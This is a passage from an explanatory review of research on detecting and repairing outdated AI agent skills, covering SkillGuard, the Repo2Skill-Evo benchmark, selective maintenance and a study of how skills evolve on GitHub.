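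Fan and colleagues tested this on pairs of skills and changes. In 599 cases where no relevant assumption had changed, SkillGuard raised no false alarms, while automatic checks of every reference had a false-alarm rate of 40%. On known changes, the best of five models caught 76% of the problems (recall), and all of its alerts were correct (100% precision).

Some of these tests were easier than real maintenance. In 349 of the 599 cases, the skill was identical or differed only in formatting. The other 250 cases changed actual values without breaking the skill. SkillGuard raised no false alarms on them, but with a sample that size the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The 76% recall also comes from a test in which SkillGuard was given the changes. When it had to discover changes to 49 real skills, its precision was 86% on a conservative count, so about one alert in seven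 was wrong.

Repair succeeded on the first round 78% of the time when the model was told exactly which assumption had failed, compared with 10% when it was told only that the skill was stale. These figures depend on the literal check in step 4, which can misjudge a repair. A skill could pass because it contains the new version number but still call a function that the new version has removed, and a correct repair could fail because it mentions the old version in a warning.

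Agents can update skills unreliably even when they are given every code change. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six agents the full code changes for new releases of software projects and asked them to update the projects' skills. The benchmark has 1,158 skills from 57 projects. Each agent's score combines the share of outdated content it removed with the share of its removals that were actually outdated. The scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. Some agents missed affected files, while others found more of the outdated content but also removed advice that was still valid.

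### Repairing only the affected parts

*When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) tested the damage done by outdated skills and a way to repair it, using two models in four kinds of task. After the environment changed, skills that had once helped could lower success by more than 10 points compared with using no skill, or raise the cost by almost 40%. In other cases, the agent succeeded as often as before but the skill saved less work. The result depended on which details were outdated and whether the agent could correct for them from what it saw.

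The repair method, called selective maintenance, doesn't need a description of the change. Take a made-up skill for downloading sales reports, which records that the Export button is in the Reports menu and that the file uses a certain date format. After a redesign moves the button to the Account menu, maintenance would go like this:

1. The system repeats checks from earlier successful runs, such as looking for the button in the Reports menu. This needs no model calls.
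2. It compares the new observations with what the skill has stored. A different background colour doesn't conflict with the skill, but the missing button does.
3. It changes the stored location of the button and leaves the date format alone.
4. It tests the updated skill. If the small repair isn't enough, for example because the site now requires a completely different process, it rebuilds the skill.

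Repairing outdated skills raised accuracy by up to 67 points and cut the number of steps by up to 37%, compared with continuing to use them unrepaired. These are the largest improvements, so a typical repair probably helps less. An outdated skill may also be worse than none, so the upkeep is justified only if an agent with the repaired skill does better than one without it.

SkillGuard and selective maintenance suit different skills. SkillGuard can detect that a package in a public registry has been renamed without running the agent, but it may miss a change inside a private website. Selective maintenance can find that change by repeating earlier checks, but only if the system has access to the site and the checks are safe to repeat. The system can safely look for a button again, but it shouldn't submit an order to test whether a form still works.

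A designer doesn't need to check every skill equally often. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, found that frequent changes are concentrated in a small group of complex skills closely tied to particular projects. It makes sense to check these skills after each release of their project, and general advice less often. If a stale skill can't be repaired quickly, switching it off is usually safer than leaving it active. In Assunção's experiment, removing the outdated instructions prevented most of the agents' attempts to use files and folders that no longer existed.
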